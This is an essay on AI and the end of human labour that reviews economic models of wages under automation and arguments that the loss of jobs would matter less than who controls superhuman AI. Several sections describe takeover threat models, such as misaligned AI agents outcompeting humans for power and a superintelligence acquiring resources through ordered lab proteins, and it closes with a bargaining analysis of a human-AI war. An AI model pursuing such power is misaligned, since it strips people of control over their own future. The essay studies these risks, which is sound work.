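# If superhuman AI makes human labour obsolete: war with AI, benign outcomes and what lies between

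## What would it mean for AI to make human labour obsolete?

Human labour would be obsolete if machines did every paid task so cheaply that people could no longer earn a living by working. Economists have discussed machines that substitute directly for workers since at least 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about them, and progress in artificial intelligence has revived and widened the subject. Some writers argue that if AI could replace all human work, wages and unemployment would be minor matters compared with who or what controlled the world. They often describe two possible futures: a war with AI, or a benign outcome in which AI or its owners provide for everyone. Their argument depends on the economic premise that human work could lose almost all of its market value. Most economists have expected the opposite, arguing that automation has so far created at least as much work as it destroyed.

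Superhuman AI does every cognitive task better than the best humans and, with robots, every physical task too. Economists more often write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a lower standard. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines it as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not want. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources, with or without violence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI as one form of existential catastrophe. People could lose all their paid work to AI that did exactly what its owners asked, without a takeover or an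 existential catastrophe.

### Why automation has not ended work so far

Predictions of technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines, have a poor record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains why with a toy economy in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour to make and a bun takes 1, so 30 units of labour produce 10 hot dogs in 10 buns. Then a machine cuts the labour needed for a hot dog to 1 unit. Standard theory predicts that some workers will move from making hot dogs to making buns, and the same 30 units will produce 15 hot dogs in 15 buns. A third of the labour would be idle if the economy still made only 10 of each.

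Yudkowsky adds that this is roughly what happened in farming. In developed countries that feed themselves, the share of people who farmed fell from 95 percent to 2 percent over four centuries, and the other 93 percent did not end up unemployed. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, which machines use up.

When a machine makes production cheaper, employment in that trade can even rise. The economist James Bessen documented this for cash machines in the United States, which grew in number from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Employment of bank tellers rose modestly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers and so was cheaper to run, and banks, with some help from deregulation, increased the number of urban branches by over 40 percent. Tellers spent less time handling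 cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

Aghion, Jones and Jones build a similar idea into a model of AI and economic growth. As machines take over one sector after another, their products get cheap, and people spend more of their income on whatever machines cannot yet make. Humans do a shrinking range of work, but each kind pays better. Francois (2019), in his *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, points out that this holds only if humans still do some things better than machines.

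Suppose that condition fails. An android goes on sale that does everything a person can do, including management, and does it better. It costs $10 to buy and $1 an hour to run. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the purchase price adds half a cent an hour, so an employer has no reason to pay a human much more than a dollar an hour. Workers who lose their jobs cannot switch to making buns or supervising androids, because androids do those jobs better too.

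Working horses have already faced a substitute of this kind. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution. Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled canal boats and moved goods over short distances. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

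One important difference between horses and people is that horses could not own the engines. But the episode suggests that a long period in which machines and a type of labour prosper together is weak evidence about what happens once a full substitute exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws the same lesson. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, he expects human wages to settle near the price of the machine substitute, perhaps below subsistence, if substitutes are cheap and arrive fast, regulation is light and property rights are secure.

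### Comparative advantage, with numbers

A trade economist would object that the android story ignores comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Someone who is worse at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, and both sides gain when each specialises and trades. The economics writer Noah Smith made this argument to people in the AI industry who took mass unemployment for granted. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024), he called the principle "very subtle, but incredibly powerful".

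Suppose an hour of AI time yields either 100 reports or 20 care visits, and an hour of human time yields either 1 report or 2 visits. The AI is a hundred times as productive at reports and ten times as productive at visits. But it gives up 5 reports for every visit it makes, while a human gives up only half a report. Humans therefore gain by making visits and buying their reports from AI.

Human earnings depend on the rent of an AI hour. If AI hours are scarce and rent at $100, a report costs $1 to produce and an AI visit costs $5. As long as AI makes at least some of the visits, a human can also charge $5 for each one, and earns $10 an hour by making two. If AI hours then multiply until they rent at $4, the cost of a visit falls to $0.20 and human earnings fall to $0.40 an hour.

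| | AI hour rents at $100 | AI hour rents at $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| Price of a care visit | $5.00 | $0.20 |
| Human earnings per hour (two visits) | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| Reports that an hour's earnings buy | 10 | 10 |
| Hours of work that buy a day's food, if food stays at $5 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

Comparative advantage holds in both columns. Even at $0.40 an hour, a human gets ten reports by making visits and only one by writing them. Defenders of the principle sometimes reply to worries about cheap AI that falling hardware costs do not lower opportunity costs. The example supports them, because an AI still gives up 5 reports to make a visit, so the human wage buys as many reports as before. If food had also become 25 times cheaper, the worker in the right-hand column could buy as much of it as the worker in the left-hand column.

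The last row changes because food requires land and energy as well as AI time. If these are scarce enough to hold a day's food at $5, the worker has to work 12.5 hours to buy it, up from half an hour. Smith accepts this point and limits his argument to the case in which people do not have to outbid AI for things like farmland and electricity. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he also complained that readers thought he had predicted plentiful good jobs, when he had claimed only that they were possible.

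*On comparative advantage and AGI* seems right to claim only that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs for humans as there are humans who want them, or pay above any given threshold. The theorem of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, so a person can gain from every trade and still be unable to buy dinner. It also assumes that a far stronger AI would choose to trade at all, which is a separate problem. The dispute over wages therefore depends on what stays scarce once AI can do everything, which could be AI time itself, land and energy, or something that only a human can supply.

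### What the formal models find

Several economists have built explicit models of this. The models are all crude, and seeing which assumption drives each result is more useful than taking any of the results at face value.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Output Y depends on the level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K. Labour is humans plus machines intelligent enough to replace them, L = H + U. While such machines are too expensive to build, U is zero and the competitive wage is αY/H, where α is labour's constant share of output, so wages rise in step with output per person. Once the machines are worth building, investors add more of them until a unit of labour earns no more than an equivalent machine, and the wage then follows the price of computers.

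In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years, and human wages then halve just as fast. The world economy speeds up from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. People who own a constant share of all capital grow rich while their labour loses its value. The result also holds when computers take over jobs gradually, and Yudkowsky defers to Hanson's model for the case where machine intelligence rises slowly through the human range.

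To study the approach to full automation more closely, Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks of varying complexity, which one could measure by the computation a machine needs for each. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a frontier of complexity, which rises as automation advances. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits total output. Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks still left to humans, and pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. With a fixed stock of capital, wages first rise and then fall. If people also invest, the growing capital stock makes labour scarce again, and wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation.

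In one version of the model, the share of tasks left to humans shrinks at a constant rate every year without ever reaching zero. The effect on wages depends on where that rate falls relative to two exact thresholds, which are 9 and 18 percent a year with the parameter values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations. Below 9 percent, faster automation means faster wage growth; at 1 percent, long-run wage growth is about 2 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, capital accumulates too slowly to keep up with automation, and wages drop until labour earns only what capital earns in the same tasks. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that whether automation benefits workers or ruins them can depend on its speed.

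Things are different if human tasks have some maximum complexity, which Korinek and Suh think plausible because the brain has finite computing capacity. Automation then reaches every task in finite time, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. When they simulate full automation within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates a large block of work quickly but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse again, but begin to recover around the ninth year as capital catches up. "Collapse" here means that the wage falls to the return on capital. The model doesn't include a cost of living, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone could live on that wage.

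As automation nears 100 percent in this model, the highest wage that the economy can support keeps rising until no tasks remain for humans, then falls abruptly. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a related result in a different framework. It finds that labour income need not disappear on the way to full automation if AI makes people productive enough in the tasks they keep or if capital grows fast enough. We can therefore infer much less about wages than it may seem from an estimate that AI can do 95 or 99 percent of tasks.

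Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the end of this process, assuming that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power (compute) and that compute grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it; his examples include producing food and energy, logistics and science. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality or literature, is supplementary, meaning growth can continue without more of it. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. After that, a worker's contribution is worth the compute it saves. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes α units of compute, and each unit can produce output worth A elsewhere, that person earns at most A × α for the hour. People may still do supplementary work, but their pay has the same ceiling, because employers would automate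 the work if it cost more.

This also explains why Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage doesn't imply that humans and AI would divide the work, with each handling its own bottlenecks. Human effort is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so any bottleneck left entirely to humans would hold back everything else, and it becomes efficient to use AI there too. A very large trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the AI does with reports and visits in the example above.

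Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, and generally higher, even though labour's share of national income goes to zero. The share falls because output grows with compute and the human contribution does not. On the figures he cites, a brain performs at most about 10^18 operations a second, while the economy's computing capacity might eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion people would then account for about one part in 10^26 of the total. Total wages don't fall, he argues, because a representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If competitive markets do not make this worthwhile, the group must be earning at least as much where it is.

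That guarantee covers workers as a whole, but particular skills can lose value, and can do so suddenly if compute is plentiful and the pace depends on breakthroughs in software. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers who withdrew to a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy, as in the example of the $5 meal. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also notes that wages and rents taken together would rise anyway, but the rents would go to people who own land.

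Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, relies mainly on the role of a fixed resource. If output depends on labour, capital and a fixed amount of land, then increasing labour and capital by the same factor raises output by a smaller factor, and an additional hour of work adds less than before. The effect can be slow. If land accounts for 10 percent of output, a thousandfold increase in both AI workers and capital would halve the wage, and doubling productivity would restore it. Barnett accepts that technological progress could outpace this effect for many years, since AI would also speed up research.

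He is pessimistic about what happens once technology can no longer improve. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so such growth must eventually stop. After that, additional AI workers push wages down. In an economy of humans alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers starve and labour becomes scarce again. But AI workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep multiplying, and bidding up the price of farmland, long after wages no longer covered a human's food.

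Barnett guesses that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance of human wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements informed by the production function, not calculated from it. Technology is unlikely to reach physical limits within 20 years, so the 20-year estimate has to depend on another mechanism he describes, in which AI workers might multiply much faster than railways, factories and other capital that takes years to build. He also argues that people could live comfortably without wages, on dividends, state support or charity. He is broadly optimistic that they would, though he does not rule out humans losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

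Korinek and Suh find a worse outcome for workers when they add a fixed factor such as minerals. If that factor has a 10 percent share, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though the supply of tasks that only humans can do never runs out. But that simulation holds general technology constant. When they instead let AI automate research, the returns to all factors rise, including wages. The case for falling wages looks strong for a world of full automation, scarce resources and stagnant technology, but it is much weaker for the decades in which technology is still improving quickly.

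### Work that people may want from people

All of this changes if buyers care who does the work. If someone will pay $30 for a visit from a human and doesn't want an AI visit at 20 cents, the human wage is no longer tied to the price of AI time. According to Hanson, if spending on exclusively human services keeps a constant share of output, wages rise with the economy again, even after machine intelligence arrives. The share need not be large. In his example it falls from 25 percent to 5, and the economy still doubles every 27 months, compared with every 18 months if no such jobs survive. He says this requires the owners of capital to place a strong special value on services that only humans can provide.

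Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give the examples of priests and judges, whose roles a society might reserve for humans even when machines could fill them. Entertainment, professional sport and companionship are other candidates. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose view *Superintelligence 17* sets beside Bostrom's, expects rich people who work well with machines to employ many others as something like personal servants, and to pay them fairly well. He gives the example of a doctor who seemed to him mostly a therapist, friend and motivational coach. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, discusses a "relational sector" as a plausible candidate for what stays scarce.

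Restrepo doubts that the human touch makes any work impossible to automate. He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, is available at any hour and never tires, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it came from a machine. On this view, a preference for humans means that AI needs more compute to make up for not being human, which raises the ceiling on human pay but doesn't remove it.

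Both sides are probably right about different services. A patient mostly wants to get well, and a sufficiently good machine can deliver that. A sports crowd wants to see what people can do, which a machine can't provide. Care visits fall somewhere in between. Nobody has shown that demand for services that require a human would be large enough to employ most adults. It could be much smaller than today's demand for labour, just as people keep far fewer horses for pleasure than they once kept for work.

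Francois proposes a less obvious source of human work, deciding what the machines should aim at. He imagines a society that gives its machines objectives in 2035 but has changed its mind by 2050, perhaps because people have come to care more about animals. Someone then has to find out what the machines have been doing, explain it to citizens, and establish what they now want. Francois thinks people could not hand this work over to machines that still follow the old objectives, however clever those machines were, and that it would take a great deal of effort in any society where everyone has a say. He explicitly assumes that fail-safes against rogue machines work. If they did not, this work would disappear along with the rest.

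### Where things stood in late 2026

Human labour was not obsolete in late 2026, and the evidence on employment was mixed. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) still treats AI that can do a large share of valuable cognitive work as a scenario to prepare for. The studies Ruan reviews find productivity gains in tasks such as professional writing and customer support, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. Estimated effects on jobs vary by place and research method. In Europe, exposure to AI was associated with growth in higher-skilled employment before generative AI arrived, while in the United States, local labour markets where firms adopted AI lost jobs. A study of the first years of chatbots found rapid adoption but only small effects on earnings and recorded hours. Most of this research concerns systems older and weaker than those in use by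 October 2026, so it is better evidence of how slowly labour markets reacted to early AI than of how current systems will affect them.

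## Why would jobs then be a secondary concern?

The argument that unemployment would be a minor matter if AI replaced all human work runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can cause lasting mass unemployment only if they do nearly every paid task better and more cheaply than people.
2. AI that could do this would also be better than people at research, strategy, persuasion and fighting.
3. Whoever or whatever directed those abilities could decide what everyone else received.
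4. People's incomes would therefore depend on who or what controlled the AI, and hardly at all on the labour market.

Suppose machines produce $100,000 worth of goods a year for every person, and nobody can earn a wage. If an elected government can tax the owners of the machines at 40 percent, it can pay everyone $40,000. If a small group controls the machines and can ignore the government, everyone else gets what the group chooses to give, which could be $90,000 or nothing. If the AI obeys nobody, the amount depends on its own goals. Wages are zero in all three cases, so a forecast of wages would not help distinguish them.

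Some writers who make this argument claim that AI would transform the world before it caused mass unemployment. Others claim that the transformation would matter more than the unemployment. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, claims that losing work and losing control would often be the same event.

### Which would come first

In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), Yudkowsky guesses, with moderate confidence, that AI won't end up causing mass unemployment, because he expects an intelligence explosion first. In this scenario, which he takes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, AI ability grows rapidly because an AI that is good enough at AI research can improve its own design. The improved version is better still at research, and the process may continue until the AI is far more intelligent than any human.

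Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its own research speed. If each further doubling needs the same amount of work, the AI finishes the next in six months and the one after in three, and it runs into physical limits within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes a year and growth stays steady. If each needs three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 1, 1.5 and then 2.25 years, so growth slows rather than explodes.

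Yudkowsky tries to estimate these returns from human evolution by comparing the selection pressure on our ancestors' brains with the resulting gains in ability. He concludes that one should arguably expect an explosion. The evidence is indirect, and it leaves out at least one constraint on AI research. An AI that thinks twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for its computers to finish an experiment.

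Businesses adopt new technology slowly, but an AI rewriting its own code would not have to wait for them. Yudkowsky thinks only advanced general AI could automate most human work, so he expects such AI to become superhuman before moderately capable systems have time to crowd people out of the economy.

Progress in AI has been more gradual than this. Human researchers have improved general-purpose AI over several years, and businesses have used each version as it came out. An intelligence explosion could still follow, since people have done most of the research so far. But it is now harder to argue that AI would have no time to affect the labour market first.

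In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming an explosion. He expects that if AI replaced all of the more than 3 million truck drivers in the United States, they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have before. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially everything that anyone pays for. Otherwise, they might look after people who want human company, do intricate work with their hands, interview their neighbours for surveys, produce training data for AI or work on small, picturesque farms. Such jobs might even pay well if automation had made the rest of the economy rich.

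Karnofsky infers that AI would have to be very advanced to make even the least skilled workers unemployable. It would need to do everything that perhaps 10 percent of people can do, which could require human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills. An AI that automated science and engineering might not need all of these. He calls such a system PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and thinks there is a solid chance it will arrive first. It could bring explosive growth, or even human extinction, while everyone still had some skill that an employer would pay for. He suspects people expect the opposite order because they assume the same things will be easy and hard for AI as for humans.

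This is probably the stronger of the two arguments about timing, because it requires only that science is easier to automate than the full range of manual and social work. However, science includes manual work too, such as running laboratories and building prototypes. If that takes robots as dexterous as a good care worker, the two kinds of AI might arrive close together.

### Which would matter more

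Yudkowsky also argues that superintelligence would change far more than jobs. He compares asking what it would do to the labour market with asking what the Moon crashing into the Earth would do to trade between the United States and China. He thinks people underestimate the change because they picture the gap between a professor and a janitor, when they should picture the one between a human and a chimpanzee. Human intelligence has stayed about the same since the invention of farming, and in that time it has produced money, industry and nearly everything else in the modern world.

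He argues that a superintelligence would not have to earn its resources. He imagines one that emails DNA sequences to laboratories, uses the proteins they send back to build molecular machinery, and then makes whatever it wants without needing customers. Karnofsky is less specific, but he also thinks that once AI can do everything that successful scientists and engineers do, "we have bigger things to worry about".

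The argument doesn't depend on the molecular machinery, which is speculative. Wages, dividends and pensions are all claims that people can enforce through courts and police. An AI, or a group of people with AI, that was strong enough to ignore the courts and police could ignore all of these claims. It would then make little difference whether someone had been living on a salary or on shares.

Yudkowsky then describes only two outcomes. If the designers solve the problem of building an AI that is nice to humans, everyone lives happily ever after. If they fail, the AI uses the atoms in human bodies for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". Neither outcome leaves poor people looking for work as janitors. He limits himself to two outcomes because he assumes that one AI outgrows everything around it. If there were many AI systems of similar strength under different owners,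 more outcomes would be possible.

The comparison with the Moon also leaves out how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Someone who thought AI would almost certainly stay under human control could agree that losing control would be far worse than losing jobs, and still reasonably focus on job losses.

### Losing work as a way of losing power

Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that it is a mistake to treat the two risks as separate issues. In her summary, the argument for extinction is that people will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Humans will then find it harder to get resources and influence, because the agents will be more capable and have different goals.

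Deliberately killing everyone would be an extreme way for an AI to get what it wants. People have always used their abilities to get their way by more ordinary means, such as earning a salary, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace expects AI to beat humans at all of these. Losing only the salary would be a terrible upheaval, though probably not the end of humanity. But she finds it implausible that humans could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy and persuasion. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

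Grace accepts that either risk could occur alone. An AI that cared about people in the right way could take every job and leave them safe, and a very capable AI could kill everyone while they still had jobs. So the two risks coincide only when AI agents have their own goals that conflict with ours. If AI systems do every job and obey their owners exactly, workers still lose power, but to other people rather than to AI.

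Some people can keep political power without doing paid work. Retired people, for example, still vote, own property and collect pensions. But they rely on other people to fund those pensions through work and to staff the courts and the army, so their example is much weaker evidence that everyone could keep political power without working.

### Does being better at every job amount to control?

AI able to replace all workers would almost certainly be good at research, strategy, persuasion and fighting, because scientists, generals, lobbyists and soldiers already do these things for a living. A society could reserve such jobs for humans, but this would not make the AI any worse at them.

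Having these skills does not by itself give anyone control. Human workers collectively have all of them, but no worker rules the world, because the skills are spread across billions of people who keep one another in check. If thousands of organisations each ran their own AI systems, incomes might still depend on property law, taxes and elections. Jobs would then be a secondary concern only in the mild sense that ownership and politics would replace wages as the source of most people's income. The stronger conclusion, that laws and elections would stop mattering, depends on the further assumption that one group, or AI systems acting together, could overpower everyone else.

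Some people could also lose their work for good long before AI did everything. A reader who replied to the *Anti-FAQ* described a kind and willing young man with an IQ of 70, who can lift light loads but reads at the level of a small child, and asked how many businesses would hire him. The reader added that modern production is fragile, so one careless worker can cost a firm far more than a wage. Yudkowsky called this the most impressive argument he had seen for the position. But he asked why the young man could not do laundry, as many people once did, and why unemployment had fallen in Germany after labour-market reforms. The claim that lasting unemployment needs near-complete automation therefore seems sound for the workforce as a whole, but less so for the people who already struggle most to find work.

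Someone could accept most of this and still regard unemployment as the root of the danger. On this view, societies look after ordinary people partly because those people produce what the society lives on. Even a selfish AI would have a reason to hire useful humans, or at worst to enslave them, but it would lose that reason once it could do everything itself. People who built a benevolent AI would still have to decide what kind of life it should maintain for them once their skills were no longer in demand.

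This argument is right that people would lose a real protection if their labour were no longer needed, but it seems to overstate how strong that protection is. Someone can be a productive worker and still occupy land that a stronger party wants more than it wants their labour. And people with land or shares can live well without working for as long as others respect their property. The danger comes from a conflict over resources that humans are too weak to win, and unemployment would be only one cause of that weakness.

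### From the laboratory to the workplace

A different objection is that no achievement in a laboratory would end people's jobs at once. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued this in a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. In the published version, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he distinguishes AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence. He argues that none of these implies any of the others, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a superintelligence meant to cure cancer would still need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

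One obstacle is reliability. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70 percent of its tasks, an employer can hand those tasks over, but if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan reports that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked into distinguishes between these two cases, so the team measured consistency separately, along with how well agents cope with small changes, whether they can tell that they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Accuracy rose dramatically across about two years of models from three leading companies, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

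Another obstacle is that AI may speed up only a small part of a job. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. On that estimate, if AI made that third ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 hours would still take 70, and each engineer would produce only about 43 percent more. He adds that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

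The American labour market in mid-2026 was consistent with this. Fortune (2026) reported an analysis by Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, who found no significant effect of AI so far. The unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June. It had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's model Claude.

Narayanan's case explains well why jobs might disappear slowly, but it is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, who already doubt that mass unemployment will be the first great change from AI. If employers take decades to adopt AI, it has more time to become powerful in other ways first. Narayanan's objection counts against Yudkowsky and Karnofsky only if the same obstacles also slow AI's route to power. Some would, since a new weapon needs testing just as a new drug does, but an AI breaking into computers or manipulating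 voters would not need a regulator's approval.

Narayanan says that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, which self-improving AI might cause. He isn't very worried about this, because a company could claim to have self-improving AI when all it had done was automate the testing of small adjustments. He expects AI to improve quickly at tasks where success is easy to check, but thinks that creativity is not one of them and that humanlike AI is still a long way off. He presents his views on creativity as hypotheses, and new models could probably undermine them sooner than the rest of his case.

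Narayanan disagrees with Grace mainly about whether people are bound to lose control, and less about how important control is. He says that AI systems owning companies and hiring and firing people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the systems were aligned. He thinks policy can prevent this, though he expects it to be hard.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind, identify a different main obstacle. As Imas summarises it, transformation depends on two thresholds. The first is competence at individual skills such as coding and mathematics, and the second is coordination, the ability of AI agents to work together, which most benchmarks do not yet measure. Following Ronald Coase, economists often explain the size of firms by the cost of organising people. A firm stops growing when doing one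 more thing itself would cost more than paying an outsider to do it. Agents that coordinated well enough could remove this limit, and the economy might then look drastically different.

Coordination matters for control as well, since running an army or a government takes far more than many skilled workers. An AI could therefore outperform every human at their own job and still be unable to take over. Imas and his co-authors also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. If they are right, and if coordination develops slowly, people could face serious economic losses well before anyone had to worry about AI seizing power.

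### The years before full obsolescence

AI could do great economic damage without making human labour obsolete. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the United States economy from 2026 to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic. In the model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Under the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment.

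The extreme scenario, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*, assumes that by 2030 AI affects about half of cognitive workers' tasks, that 90 percent of the affected work is automated rather than assisted, and that no new cognitive tasks replace it.

| By 2030 | Without AI's effects | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among people who began in cognitive jobs | 2.9% | 17.9% |
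| Labour's share of income | 60% | 45.2% |
| Capital's share of income | 40% | 54.8% |

Unemployment across the economy reaches 11.9 percent. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher because labour there becomes relatively scarce. This resembles Karnofsky's suggestion that the jobs AI can't do might pay well.

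In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32.4 percent above its path without AI. If output without AI is 100, labour receives 60 of it. With AI, labour receives 45.2 percent of 132.4, which is also about 60. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from 40 to about 73. A transfer of around 9 percent of GDP could make up the cognitive workers' losses, but no government has ever made transfers on that scale to people displaced by technology.

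Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, and their model leaves out recessions and financial crises. Anthropic surveyed American adults about what they expected from AI, and the median answers implied a much milder outcome, with GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI and cognitive employment down 4.2 percent. McCrory, one of the paper's authors, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

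Even in the extreme scenario, most people still work for a living and the government can still tax capital, so whether displaced workers can pay their rent depends on wages, benefits and how quickly they find new jobs. These are ordinary questions of economic policy. The argument that jobs are secondary is persuasive for a world where human labour is fully obsolete, but it does not cover the years before that, which could be the only years many of today's workers have to plan for.

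Unemployment figures may also miss some of the harm in those years. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* replies to an essay by David Oks, who thinks the panic about AI and jobs is overblown. It grants that Oks could be right about comparative advantage and bottlenecks, but argues that people could stay employed while the labour market became structurally worse for them.

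Many economists now think the transition itself is urgent. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They mention risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as major gains in living standards. They call for institutions to steer AI towards complementing people. Korinek, one of the organisers, says that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

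Nearly 2,000 people signed the statement within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributed the broad support to its short, vague wording. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and that nobody had needed to steer the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, argued that the current focus on artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and that steering AI must therefore be a first priority.

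Cochrane and Acemoglu disagree about whether governments should steer AI, but steering is possible only while people can still change what AI companies build and how employers use it. The statement does not mention that people could lose this ability. Yudkowsky and Grace would regard this as its most important omission, while Narayanan is cautiously optimistic because people can choose how AI is used.

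## Why might humans and AI go to war?

For humans and AI to fight a war, each side would have to be able to hurt the other and withstand an attack. Even then, a clash of interests would not be enough to explain the war, because war harms the winner as well as the loser and most opponents settle their disputes without one.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is puzzling because, however it ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting destroyed. To explain a war between rational opponents, we therefore have to explain why they failed to reach a settlement, not just show that they were hostile and well armed.

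Suppose that A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A settlement that gives A a share x is better than war for both sides whenever

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The settlements that meet this condition make up the bargaining range. Its width is the total value that war would destroy, so such settlements exist as long as war would destroy any.

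For example, suppose humans and an AI are competing for resources worth 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.4, and humans would lose 15 and the AI 10 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 40 − 10 = 30 from war. Humans can expect 60 − 15 = 45, so they would rather concede up to 55 than fight. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives the AI between 30 and 55 than with war.

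This result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the prize as finely as they want. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable. Two princes can't share a throne, but one could take money instead, or they could in principle draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really cases in which the sides can't bind themselves to a deal. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, illustrates why with two countries that might agree to draw lots for a holy site. Whoever lost the draw would have no more reason to give up the site than before.

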